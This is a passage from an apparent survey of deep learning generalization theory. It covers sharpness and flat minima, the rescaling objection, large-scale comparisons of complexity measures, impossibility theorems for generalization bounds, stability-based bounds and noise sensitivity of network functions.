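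They measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss in a small box around the trained weights. For each weight w, the box extended 0.001(|w| + 1) in either direction. They expressed the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss. TIMIT is a collection of recorded speech, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories.

| Data and network | Test error, small batch (%) | Test error, large batch (%) | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
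|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT, fully connected | 36.0 | 40.6 | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet type | 20.0 | 22.7 | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG type | 10.8 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet type | 50.4 | 53.6 | 29.9 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG type | 36.9 | 42.2 | 12.8 | 422 |

Even at the sharp minima, the loss rose steeply in only around 5% of directions. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the randomness of small batches pushes the weights out of narrow valleys but not wide ones. In support, they started large-batch training from weights that small-batch training had reached. After enough small-batch training, the large-batch run ended at a flatter minimum with better test accuracy.

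One of their experiments fits the explanation badly. With data augmentation, large batches gave slightly lower test errors than small ones on both VGG-type networks, but the large-batch networks had sharpness values of 469 and 271. The gap in test error closed while most of the gap in sharpness remained.

Hoffer and colleagues replied in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) that the problem was too few weight updates. A larger batch means fewer updates per pass over the data, and the gap disappeared when they adjusted for this. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, also cites Goyal and colleagues, who trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy.

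### The rescaling objection

Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this to change a network's sharpness without changing its function. Multiplying the first layer of a two-layer network by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves every output the same.

The smallest example has one hidden unit, with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, and one training example with input 1 and correct output 1. For positive u, the network's output is uv and the squared loss is (uv − 1)². The second derivatives of the loss are 2v² with respect to u and 2u² with respect to v.

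| | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature in u | 2 | 0.02 |
| Curvature in v | 2 | 200 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 4 | 200.02 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to v | 0.01 | 1 |

The second layer's curvature has risen a hundredfold and the first layer's has fallen a hundredfold. The largest eigenvalue equals the trace here, because the loss doesn't change along the curve uv = 1. A factor of 1,000 would raise the second layer's curvature a millionfold. Dinh and colleagues prove that almost any minimum of a ReLU network has an equally good copy whose λ_max and trace are as large as one likes. They prove the same for Keskar and colleagues' measure, except for a version that searches only random directions. If flatness means the volume of the connected low-loss region, every minimum is infinitely flat, because the region includes all the rescaled copies.

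Normalization makes the problem worse. If a layer divides its incoming weights by their overall length, scaling up those weights makes the minimum look as flat as one likes without changing the function. Zhang and Louis (2025) prove in *Position* that, for networks with this property, two different schedules of step size and weight decay can give the same function at every training step while measures that depend on weight size grow by orders of magnitude.

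The objection does not invalidate PAC-Bayes bounds. The bound above holds for both columns of the table, but it is worse for the second, where the weights are larger and the minimum is sharper. Dinh and colleagues attribute the problem to replacing the divergence with flatness, because a change of coordinates applied to both distributions preserves the divergence but can change the flatness. Their result leaves open whether the minima that training finds differ in sharpness for a good reason.

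### Measures that ignore rescaling

The main reply was to measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Kwon and colleagues' adaptive sharpness (2021) is the largest rise in loss when each weight w changes by at most ρ|w|. For small changes, the average version multiplies each weight's curvature by the square of that weight and adds the products. In the example above, the sum is 1·2 + 1·2 = 4 before rescaling and 100·0.02 + 0.01·200 = 4 afterwards.

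Once a classifier labels all its training examples correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers both the usual classification loss and its adaptive sharpness towards zero, without changing any answer. Some researchers therefore normalize the outputs before measuring sharpness.

Invariance still leaves many measures to choose from. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a linear model in which each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, the average adaptive sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ|, and the worst-case version is the largest |βᵢ|. A small sum is a good sign for generalization if the true rule uses only a few of the inputs, but a small maximum is a better sign if the rule uses all of them about equally. The right measure therefore depends on the data, and nobody knows which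 one suits photographs or text. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another invariant measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization. It also notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalization.

### Test error in modern networks

Most early evidence linking sharpness to generalization came from convolutional networks trained on small image collections. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger models, mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower. If flatter models generalize better, this correlation should be well above zero.

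They first compared 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on whether they normalized the outputs. They then compared 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on the same task from different random seeds. On one harder test set, the copies' errors ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

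A third group consisted of 72 versions of CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the best ones on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On sketches and other unusual images, the sharper models were consistently better. (People often expect flat minima to help with such a change of data.)

Some of these models did not fit their training data perfectly, which might have hidden a relationship between sharpness and test error. So Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones had clearly lower test error. But across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one version of the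 measure and −0.36 with the other. For transformers it fell as low as −0.68. The researchers tried twelve definitions of sharpness and found no consistent support even for the weaker claim that the very flattest models generalize well.

### Flat minima that generalize badly

The best argument that flatness helps generalization is that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that seeks flat minima, often lowers test error, particularly for vision transformers. Foret and colleagues published SAM in 2021. Each step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

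In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether lower sharpness is why some networks generalize better. In their test problem, an input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples with d = 30 and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

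If the hidden units have no bias (a constant that sets when a unit switches on), the flattest networks that fit the data all generalize, given somewhat more than d examples. In the proof, low sharpness limits the sum, over hidden units, of the length of the incoming weight vector times the size of the outgoing weight. A standard bound on Rademacher complexity then implies that these networks generalize.

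Adding a bias breaks the result. Each unit can now respond to a single training example and to no other input. A network built from such units stores the training labels and outputs zero for everything else, so it classifies no unseen input correctly. It is nevertheless as flat as any perfect fit can be. At a perfect fit with squared loss, the trace is

tr H = (2/n) · ( ‖g₁‖² + … + ‖gₙ‖² ),

where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on training example i with respect to the weights. Fitting a label of +1 or −1 forces ‖gᵢ‖² to be at least 2√(d + 1), so the trace can't go below 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30. The memorizing network reaches this minimum. So does a network with four active units that computes the product correctly for every input. The trace cannot tell them apart.

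In experiments with the bias, SAM found a much flatter network than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but its test error was much higher. When Wen and colleagues added a simplified normalization of the hidden layer, SAM instead found a network that generalized almost perfectly. Some of the flattest networks still only memorize the training data in that case, so something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to one that generalizes. The networks are tiny, and Wen and colleagues don't claim that large ones behave the same way, but a theory based on sharpness alone would have to explain these results too.

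### Transformers and curvature criteria in 2026

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tested GPT-2 and again found standard sharpness unreliable. It reports a strong negative correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test loss when the model is trained with AdamW, a common optimizer for language models. A measure based on the long-run movement of the weights during training did better.

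Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use flatness to prove a generalization bound. They consider functions of T bits that are sums of ω terms, each depending on whether the number of ones among D chosen bits is even. For each function, they construct by hand a small transformer that computes it, and show that the trace of its Hessian grows at most in proportion to ωD³. They then apply a PAC-Bayes bound, assuming that training finds a perfect fit with weights no larger and sharpness no greater than their construction's.

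With T = 20, ω = 10 and D = 2, the bound is non-vacuous for 8,192 training examples if one of its terms is measured numerically. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples, although only about a million different inputs exist. Trained transformers were about a hundred times smaller and flatter than the construction by the paper's measures, but the bound's assumption about them does not follow from any known property of training.

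Takeuchi's information criterion, which dates from 1976, combines curvature with noise. For small models with plenty of data, it estimates the gap between training and test loss by a term proportional to

tr(H⁻¹C),

where C measures how much the gradients differ between examples. Sampling noise shifts the minimum, and it shifts it further in a flat direction than in a sharp one with the same noise. At a fixed noise level, higher curvature therefore reduces the estimated gap, contrary to the flat-minimum argument. Rescaling the layers changes H and C by the same factors, so it leaves the exact criterion alone.

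Naganuma and colleagues estimated the criterion for more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures. It correlated well with the generalization gap when networks were close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training. The correlation disappeared outside that regime. In their larger experiments, the trace of H alone did not correlate with the gap. They tested no transformers. They also estimated the criterion from validation data, so it doesn't explain the gap from the training set alone.

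### Step size and sharpness

Sharpness has proved much more useful for describing training than for explaining generalization. In a direction with curvature h, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is larger than 2/η, the weights overshoot by more each time, so gradient descent cannot settle at that minimum. In the two-weight example, the minimum at u = v = 1 is stable for step sizes below 0.5, while its rescaled copy is stable only for step sizes below about 0.01.

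When every step uses the whole training set, the largest curvature tends to become inversely proportional to the step size, a regime known as the edge of stability. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list it among the simple empirical laws of the field. (There are also proofs that noise in gradient descent lowers curvature in some settings.)

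Andriushchenko and colleagues found that larger steps also lead to flatter minima as measured by adaptive sharpness. This would explain why the correlations change sign. Large steps often help when training a convolutional network from scratch, so flat minima coincide with low test errors. In fine-tuning CLIP, large steps damage features learned from a much larger data set, and the flatter models do worse on unusual images.

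Kaur and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Naganuma and colleagues, varied the training method and measured λ_max and test error. Larger learning rates and SAM lowered λ_max, but their benefit for test error vanished with larger batches. Batch normalization improved generalization without consistently lowering λ_max.

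## Tests of the measures, and a proof of their limits (2019–2026)

By 2019 there were dozens of complexity measures based on weight size, margins, compressibility or sharpness, and most papers had tested theirs on a small set of networks. Such tests can mislead because changing the batch size, for example, may lower both a measure and the generalization gap even if the two are otherwise unrelated. Larger comparisons followed, and then a proof that no measure of the usual kind can give tight bounds in every case.

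### Comparing measures on 10,000 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, computed more than 40 measures for the same collection of networks. They trained 3^7 = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of batch size, learning rate, optimizer, weight decay, dropout, width and depth. Five repetitions and a second data set of photographed house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

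Jiang and colleagues stopped each run at the same training loss. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in generalization. They discarded the networks that failed to reach this loss, which were fewer than 5% of the total. They also left out data augmentation, because many networks trained with it could not fit the data closely enough.

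They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the generalization gap, so a measure that ordered every pair of networks correctly would score 1. A measure can do well on this test just by tracking depth, because deeper networks in this collection nearly always had smaller gaps. One that tracked depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, using 729 groups of three networks for each setting. They averaged the rank correlation over these groups, then over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores just 0.11 this way.

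The table gives results for some of the measures. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. Gradient noise is the variance of the gradients at the end of training. For comparison, the last row shows how well the true gap would do with a random error of about two percentage points added.

| Measure | All pairs | Average over settings | Lowest score for one setting |
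|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 (depth) |
| Product of spectral norms, with correction terms | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 (depth) |
| Distance from initialization | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.83 (dropout) |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.52 (dropout) |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 (learning rate) |
| PAC-Bayes bound with equal noise in every weight | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.09 (width) |
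| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.36 (dropout) |
| Worst-case sharpness, changes scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.15 (dropout) |
| Gradient noise | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.12 (dropout) |
| True gap with random error | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.36 (width) |

The spectral measure, which is similar to the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, was negatively correlated with the generalization gap for all seven settings. For example, it rose with depth, while the gap fell. More dropout also reduced the gap but increased most of the norms. Distance from initialization did worse than the size of the weights, contrary to theories that favour solutions close to the starting point. Its correlation with the gap was still negative among networks trained without weight decay.

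The best measure was similar to the one Keskar and colleagues had used. It is how far the weights can move, each in proportion to its size, before training error reaches 10%. Averaged over settings, it slightly outperformed the true generalization gap with random error added, but it did much worse than that baseline when all pairs of networks were compared together.

To get closer to cause and effect, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much information a measure gives about which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two training settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054. The true gap scored about the same with a random error of five percentage points added, and 0.16 with an error of two points.

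These were fairly small convolutional networks trained on two image collections. The success of sharpness did not carry over to the transformers that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested in 2023.

### Worst settings and fragile measures

Averages can hide failures. If a measure captures the reason why networks generalize, it should predict the effect of every change in training, including those it handles worst. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore scored each measure by its worst setting. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The worst-case sharpness bound scores 0.40 on average but −0.36 for dropout. Only three of the measures listed stay above zero for every setting, and the path norm barely does. (These figures are still averages over 729 groups, so they conceal some failures too.)

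Rank correlations also ignore the size of a change. If a measure rises a millionfold while the gap rises by a tenth of a percentage point, the pair still counts as correctly ordered. Zhang and Louis looked for such mismatches by changing one training setting at a time and comparing its effects on a measure and on test error. They call a measure fragile if it changes drastically when test error barely changes.

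One of their tests trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was around 10^5 for small training sets and fell steadily as they grew. With the optimizer Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 10^5 and 10^6 and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Test error barely differed between the three versions.

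An earlier result from linear regression may explain this. Zhang and Louis had shown that the same norm can keep changing or level off as data is added, depending on which perfect fit the training method produces. A curve of the path norm may therefore reflect the optimizer more than the data.

The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training examples. At the same learning rate, it slowly declined with stochastic gradient descent and rose with Adam. In another test, with partly random labels, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the relationship between the path norm and the share of wrong labels.

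PAC-Bayes measures based on noise in the weights were less sensitive to the optimizer. But one of the best-regarded gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though networks make far more mistakes on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. A measure can therefore rank networks trained on one data set reasonably well and still not reflect that another data set is harder. The only measure in these tests that separated the data sets was a PAC-Bayes bound based on how likely random weights are to fit the training data.

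### A bad case for every measure

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, asked whether a better measure could ever give tight bounds for all learning algorithms and all sources of data. They considered bounds of the form

test error ≤ training error + C(h, S),

where S is the training set, h is the function that the algorithm returns, and C is any complexity measure. Most of the bounds based on weight size, compression or sharpness arguably have this form. A test on held-out data does not, because it uses examples outside S.

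To make the question precise, Gastpar and colleagues define estimability. An estimator takes h and S and returns a guess at the test error of h. A hypothesis class is estimable with accuracy ε, for n examples and failure probability δ, if there is a single estimator for which

|estimate − test error| < ε

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It must hold for every algorithm that returns functions from the class, and for every source of data that some function in the class labels perfectly. Adding ε to such an estimate gives an upper bound that is less than 2ε too high, so an accurate estimator always yields a tight bound.

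They also define a setting as "overparameterized" if there are too few examples to learn all the rules under consideration, regardless of the number of weights. Formally, there is a collection of data sources for which any algorithm, given n examples from a source picked at random, has a test error of at least α with probability greater than β. Large networks with arbitrary labels fit this definition.

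A short argument shows that every complexity measure fails somewhere in such a setting. Suppose C gives a valid bound. Consider the learner that looks at every function with zero training error and returns the one with the lowest C. Call this function g, and call the true rule h*. The true rule also fits the training data perfectly, so g's score can be no higher than the score of h*. Since the bound is valid and g makes no training mistakes,

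test error of g ≤ C(g, S) ≤ C(h*, S).

But no learner can learn all the rules, so for some true rule this learner often has a test error of at least α. Whenever that happens, C(h*, S) is at least α too. A different learner that ignores the data and always returns h* has no test error, yet its bound on the same data is at least α.

The bound depends only on the function and the training set, so it gives the same value however a learner arrived at the function. This holds even for the second learner, which nobody could have built without knowing the answer. The Occam bound, for instance, is vacuous for a function with a very long description, even if that function is exactly right.

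### How common the failures are

Gastpar and colleagues then proved that the failures are widespread, not confined to a single odd learner, if the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples.

Their theorem uses a set of d inputs that the class can label in all 2^d ways. The source draws these inputs with equal probability, and the true labelling is one of the 2^d, picked at random. Compare two learners that both fit the training data perfectly:

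- One happens to favour the true labelling and returns it, so its test error is 0.
- The other returns a random labelling that fits the training data. At least half of the inputs are missing from the training set, and it gets about half of those wrong, so its test error is about 1/4 or more.

In both cases the estimator receives a training set and a labelling that fits it. Every such combination is equally likely in the two cases, so the estimator must give the same answer in both. Any answer is at least 1/8 away from either 0 or 1/4, so it is off by about 1/8 or more in at least one case. With n examples, this lower bound is (d − n)/4d, up to a term that vanishes for large d.

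Any estimator therefore either fails about half the time for learners that return the true labelling, or fails for nearly half of all pairs of a perfectly fitting algorithm and a labelling. Gastpar and colleagues summarize this as failure on at least 49% of pairs of algorithm and distribution.

This percentage is not an estimate of how often bounds fail on tasks that people care about. It gives equal weight to all 2^d labellings, almost all of which are as patternless as the random labels Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used in 2016. Gastpar and colleagues point out that the inputs can be ordinary photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10, but the labels in this example are still arbitrary.

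### Bounds that take the algorithm into account

An estimator can do better if it also receives a full description of the learning algorithm. For example, if the algorithm always returns the same function, the training error is an excellent estimate by Hoeffding's inequality. Similarly, there might be a tight bound that works only for stochastic gradient descent.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that such bounds face a trade-off. In an overparameterized setting, if an algorithm learns certain rules well, no estimator can reliably determine across all the possible rules whether the algorithm has succeeded. Their main example is the class of parity functions. A parity function outputs whether a particular subset of its input bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns a parity function has a test error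 of either 0 or 1/2.

Suppose the inputs have 100 bits, the learner gets 60 random examples, and it is biased toward parity functions that use only the first 60 bits. Each example gives one equation for which bits the function uses. With a probability of about 29%, the 60 equations have exactly one solution among these functions, whatever the labels are. The learner then returns this solution, which fits the training data perfectly. The solution is correct if the true function uses only the first 60 bits, but wrong on half of all inputs if the true function uses any of the other 40.

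The training labels look like coin flips in both cases, so knowing the algorithm does not help. An estimate of 1/4 is off by 1/4 either way, and an estimate closer to one of the possible errors is further from the other.

When a learner has a preference of this kind and fewer examples than bits, every estimator of its test error is off by at least 1/4 with a probability of at least 14% for some parity function. That minimum probability rises to 32% if the learner involves no randomness and has at least six examples. The result is stronger with more labels. For an analogous class with 11 labels, no estimator can guarantee being within 0.45 of the true test error with a probability of 60%, while choosing at random between the two possible test errors would succeed half the time.

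Neural networks can represent parity functions, and specially designed networks can learn some of these functions by gradient descent, so the trade-off applies to at least some networks.

These theorems rule out a bound that is tight for all algorithms and all sources of data, or for all sources of data with an algorithm of the kind above. They do not show that a given bound is loose for a given network and dataset. Bounds can be tight under extra assumptions, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating which sources of data a bound is meant for, or assuming something about the algorithm that prevents it from learning sets of rules like the preferred parities. A theorem about photographs could exclude labels that depend on the parity of thousands of pixels.

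Gastpar and colleagues' theorems help explain why so many bounds are loose. A bound proved without assumptions about the data must also hold for data distributions where the same function, learned from the same training set, has a high test error, so it cannot be low when the test error happens to be low. They acknowledge that others may not care about tightness in every case, since anyone can compute a bound for a trained network and compare it with the test error. That objection is reasonable for practical use.

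### Stable algorithms

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues extended the parity result to other sets of functions that disagree with each other on about half of all inputs. They also proved that every class with a large enough VC dimension d contains a set of functions that makes estimates unreliable when there are at most √d/10 training examples. If a learner picks from this set whenever one of its members fits the examples, every estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6, averaged over a suitable collection of data sources. For a VC dimension of 140 million, roughly that of the small AlexNet, the result covers training sets of up to about 1,200 examples. They list the range between √d and d examples as an open question.

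Learners of this kind are unstable, because changing a few training examples can make them switch to a function that disagrees with the previous one on half of all inputs. Conversely, Gastpar and colleagues proved that a sufficiently stable algorithm has a tight bound. Stability helps because we can train a network without some of the examples and then test it on them. If leaving them out hardly changes the loss, this test also gives a good estimate for the network trained on all the data.

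Stability, an old idea in learning theory, directly limits the generalization gap. If we train one network, then replace one of its training examples with a fresh example z and train a second network, z is new to the first network but a training example for the second. The average difference between their losses on z therefore equals the expected gap between test and training loss. If replacing one example never changes the loss on any input by more than γ, the expected gap is at most γ.

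The averaged form of stability thus equals the generalization gap, so it explains the gap only if we can derive it from how training works. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) does this for stochastic gradient descent, assuming that the loss is smooth and convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) restates the argument.

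Run the method on two training sets that differ in one example, taking one example per step in the same order. When a step uses an example that both sets contain, it never moves the two sets of weights further apart, provided that the step is small enough. When it uses the example that differs, it moves them apart by at most 2Lη, where η is the step size and L limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. The loss then differs by at most L times the distance between the weights. Averaging over which example differs gives

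expected gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of all step sizes).

With L = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, each pass over the data adds 0.02 to the bound, so it reaches 1 after 50 passes.

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so two runs can drift apart much faster than they would with a convex loss, and the version of the bound for networks becomes useless after a few passes. The evidence that faster training helps is also mixed. Jiang and colleagues found that networks that took more steps to reach a training loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller generalization gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.26 between the number of steps and the gap.

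If an algorithm were stable enough, its bound would be very good. For losses between 0 and 1, later theorems limit the gap with high probability to roughly γ + 1/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Liu and Lu (2020) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that no theorem covering all such algorithms can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With 50,000 examples, 1/√n is about 0.004, so the hard part is showing that γ is small.

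Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker try to compute the stability of a particular training run with methods from software verification. Their program trains with intervals instead of single numbers. For each weight, it tracks a range that is certain to contain the final value even if up to k training examples had been replaced. From these ranges it calculates how much the loss could change.

A calculation for one training set does not yet limit the average gap over all training sets, because other sets might be much less stable. The program therefore calculates a limit U_k on the instability of all training sets that differ from the actual one in at most k examples, and takes the largest value of

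U_k · e^(−k/√n).

More distant training sets get less weight because a random sample is unlikely to be that unusual. A correction for random variation in sampling then multiplies the result by a constant, about 3.9 for 95% confidence.

This requires finite ranges, which the program checks, but not convexity. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other rigorous stability bounds for small networks on MNIST and for the final classification layers of larger models, including one that detected hate speech using the language model Gemma 4. But they became looser with every added layer, because the ranges grow as the program carries them through the network. They limit the average gap over training sets, so they do not directly cover the trained network. The practical version also needs a held-out sample, which one could use to measure the test error instead.

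Stability also replaces the incomputable term in bounds based on the path the weights take during training, as in *Mutual Information Free Topological Generalization Bounds via Stability* (2025). No one has yet proved that ordinary training of large networks is stable enough to give a tight bound.

### Guarantees or predictions

Some theorists have concluded that worst-case guarantees are the wrong goal. Simon and colleagues argue for a theory that accurately predicts the typical behaviour of training, even if it provides no rigorous bound. They call it "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics, where statistical mechanics describes a system's overall behaviour without following every particle.

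In linear regression, for example, an average-case calculation uses assumptions about the features and noise to derive the whole double descent curve, while a worst-case bound gives only an upper limit on the test error.

Simon and colleagues think such a theory is already emerging. They point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and to the limit of infinitely wide networks, which is easier to analyze than real networks. They also note that simple formulas describe how the loss falls as models and data sets grow, that engineers can choose settings such as the learning rate on a small network and transfer them to a large one, and that different networks often learn similar internal representations. Predictions are comparatively easy to test because researchers can record every weight and gradient during training.

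Gastpar and colleagues' theorems give this approach some support, since they show that tight results need assumptions about the data or the algorithm. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will break down in many small or handcrafted cases, presumably including learners that return the right answer by luck. The drawback is that a prediction about typical data may be wrong for an unusual data set without warning, whereas a valid bound fails only with a known small probability.

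LawrenceC, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, agreed in 2026 that the older programme had failed but was sceptical about its replacement. LawrenceC's post about Nagarajan and Kolter's results, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, concludes that a successful theory would have to depend much more strongly on the algorithm and the data than the spectral-norm bounds do. It would also have to give up worst-case guarantees over a whole class of functions, and handle small irregularities near the training data while still capturing the large-scale pattern. LawrenceC wrote that nobody had produced such results, though the non-vacuous compression bounds are a partial exception.

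LawrenceC complained that learning mechanics had lowered its ambitions too far, since it had few practical applications apart from transferring settings between networks and did not even try to explain what any particular network had learned. LawrenceC softened this view within days, after reading more about the theory of very wide networks, especially a version in which the hidden layers learn new features during training. That work had progressed steadily and made predictions that experiments confirmed. LawrenceC still thought that an explanation of why networks trained by gradient descent generalize was far from established.

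## Noise sensitivity and the functions random networks compute (2018–2026)

Most measures in the large comparisons depend on a network's weights, so two networks that give the same answer to every input can get very different scores. Noise sensitivity, the probability that randomly perturbing the input changes the output, depends only on the function. Since 2018, experiments and theorems have shown that many neural networks favour functions with low noise sensitivity, even before training. According to a related argument, simple functions take up a larger share of the possible weight settings, so training would tend to find them by chance alone.

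### Flipping bits

The mathematics is simplest for functions that take n bits and return +1 or −1. O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021) defines the noise sensitivity of such a function f at δ as the probability that f(x) and f(y) differ, where x is a random input and y is a copy of x with each bit flipped independently with probability δ.

A related quantity, average sensitivity, is the number of input bits that would change the function's output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. The table compares three functions, using δ = 0.05 for noise sensitivity.

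| Function | Noise sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a single bit | 5% | 1 |
| Majority of n bits, for large n | about 14% | about 0.8√n |
| Parity of 20 bits | about 44% | 20 |

The single-bit function changes only when that bit flips, which has probability δ. Parity on k bits changes whenever an odd number of them flip, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2δ)^k)/2. Majority changes only if the vote was close, and its noise sensitivity approaches arccos(1 − 2δ)/π as n grows.

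For very small δ, noise sensitivity is roughly δ times average sensitivity, but this approximation can be far off at ordinary noise levels. For example, majority on 10,001 bits has an average sensitivity of about 80. At δ = 0.05, the approximation gives a noise sensitivity of about 4, which is impossible because noise sensitivity is a probability.

Low noise sensitivity implies that a function is close to a polynomial of low degree. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity of a set of bits is simply their product, and every function is a sum of such products in exactly one way. For example, the majority of three bits is

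½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1. Their total over products of k bits is the function's Fourier weight at degree k, or W_k. Three-bit majority has W₁ = 3/4 and W₃ = 1/4. Each degree contributes to the noise sensitivity as a parity of that many bits would:

noise sensitivity = ½ · [ (1 − (1 − 2δ))·W₁ + (1 − (1 − 2δ)²)·W₂ + … + (1 − (1 − 2δ)ⁿ)·W_n ].

With δ = 0.05, this gives 7.1% for three-bit majority. Products of many bits contribute almost half their weight to the noise sensitivity, so a function with low noise sensitivity can't have much weight on them. O'Donnell proves that the weight above degree 1/δ is at most three times the noise sensitivity.

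Functions with little weight at high degrees are also easier to learn. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) describes Linial, Mansour and Nisan's method for learning them. It estimates each low-degree coefficient by multiplying every training label by the corresponding product of bits and averaging the results. A function of 100 bits has about 10^30 possible inputs but only 5,051 coefficients of degree two or lower. If the weight above the chosen degree is at most ε, the method learns the function to within an error of 2ε, given enough examples. This guarantee assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is far from true of photographs.

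### Image classifiers

For images, researchers measure how much small changes in the pixels affect the output. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) used the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the network's class probabilities with respect to the pixel values. Adding random noise of small variance s to every pixel changes the probabilities by a squared distance of about s‖J‖² on average, where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. They averaged ‖J‖ over test images, without using the labels.

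Novak et al. (2018) trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image collections and kept almost only those that fitted the training data perfectly. On every collection, networks with a smaller Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalization gap. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Random labels increased both the norm and the gap compared with true labels, so the norm distinguishes memorizing from learning. Data augmentation, ReLU units and small batches reduced both.

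Novak and colleagues found that an MNIST network was much less sensitive to changes in its input near the training images than elsewhere. When they moved the input along an ellipse through three training digits, the Jacobian norm fell sharply near each digit. The norm stayed roughly constant along random ellipses, which pass nowhere near real digits.

The Jacobian of the output probabilities predicted test performance better than the Jacobian of the raw outputs. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly respond to small changes in the raw outputs, so the better measure partly reflects the network's confidence. Some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the work to convolutional networks and found that sensitivity measured before training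 also predicted test loss.

Novak and colleagues explain the correlation by noting that small changes to a photograph rarely change what it shows. They warn against assuming the same for tasks such as weather forecasting.

### Networks with random weights

If sensitivity before training predicts the outcome, part of the preference for simple functions must come from the architecture. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that this preference exists in very wide ReLU networks that classify n-bit strings and have random Gaussian weights.

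Their first theorem concerns the nearest input that gets a different answer. On average, reaching it takes at least about

√( n / (2π ln n) )

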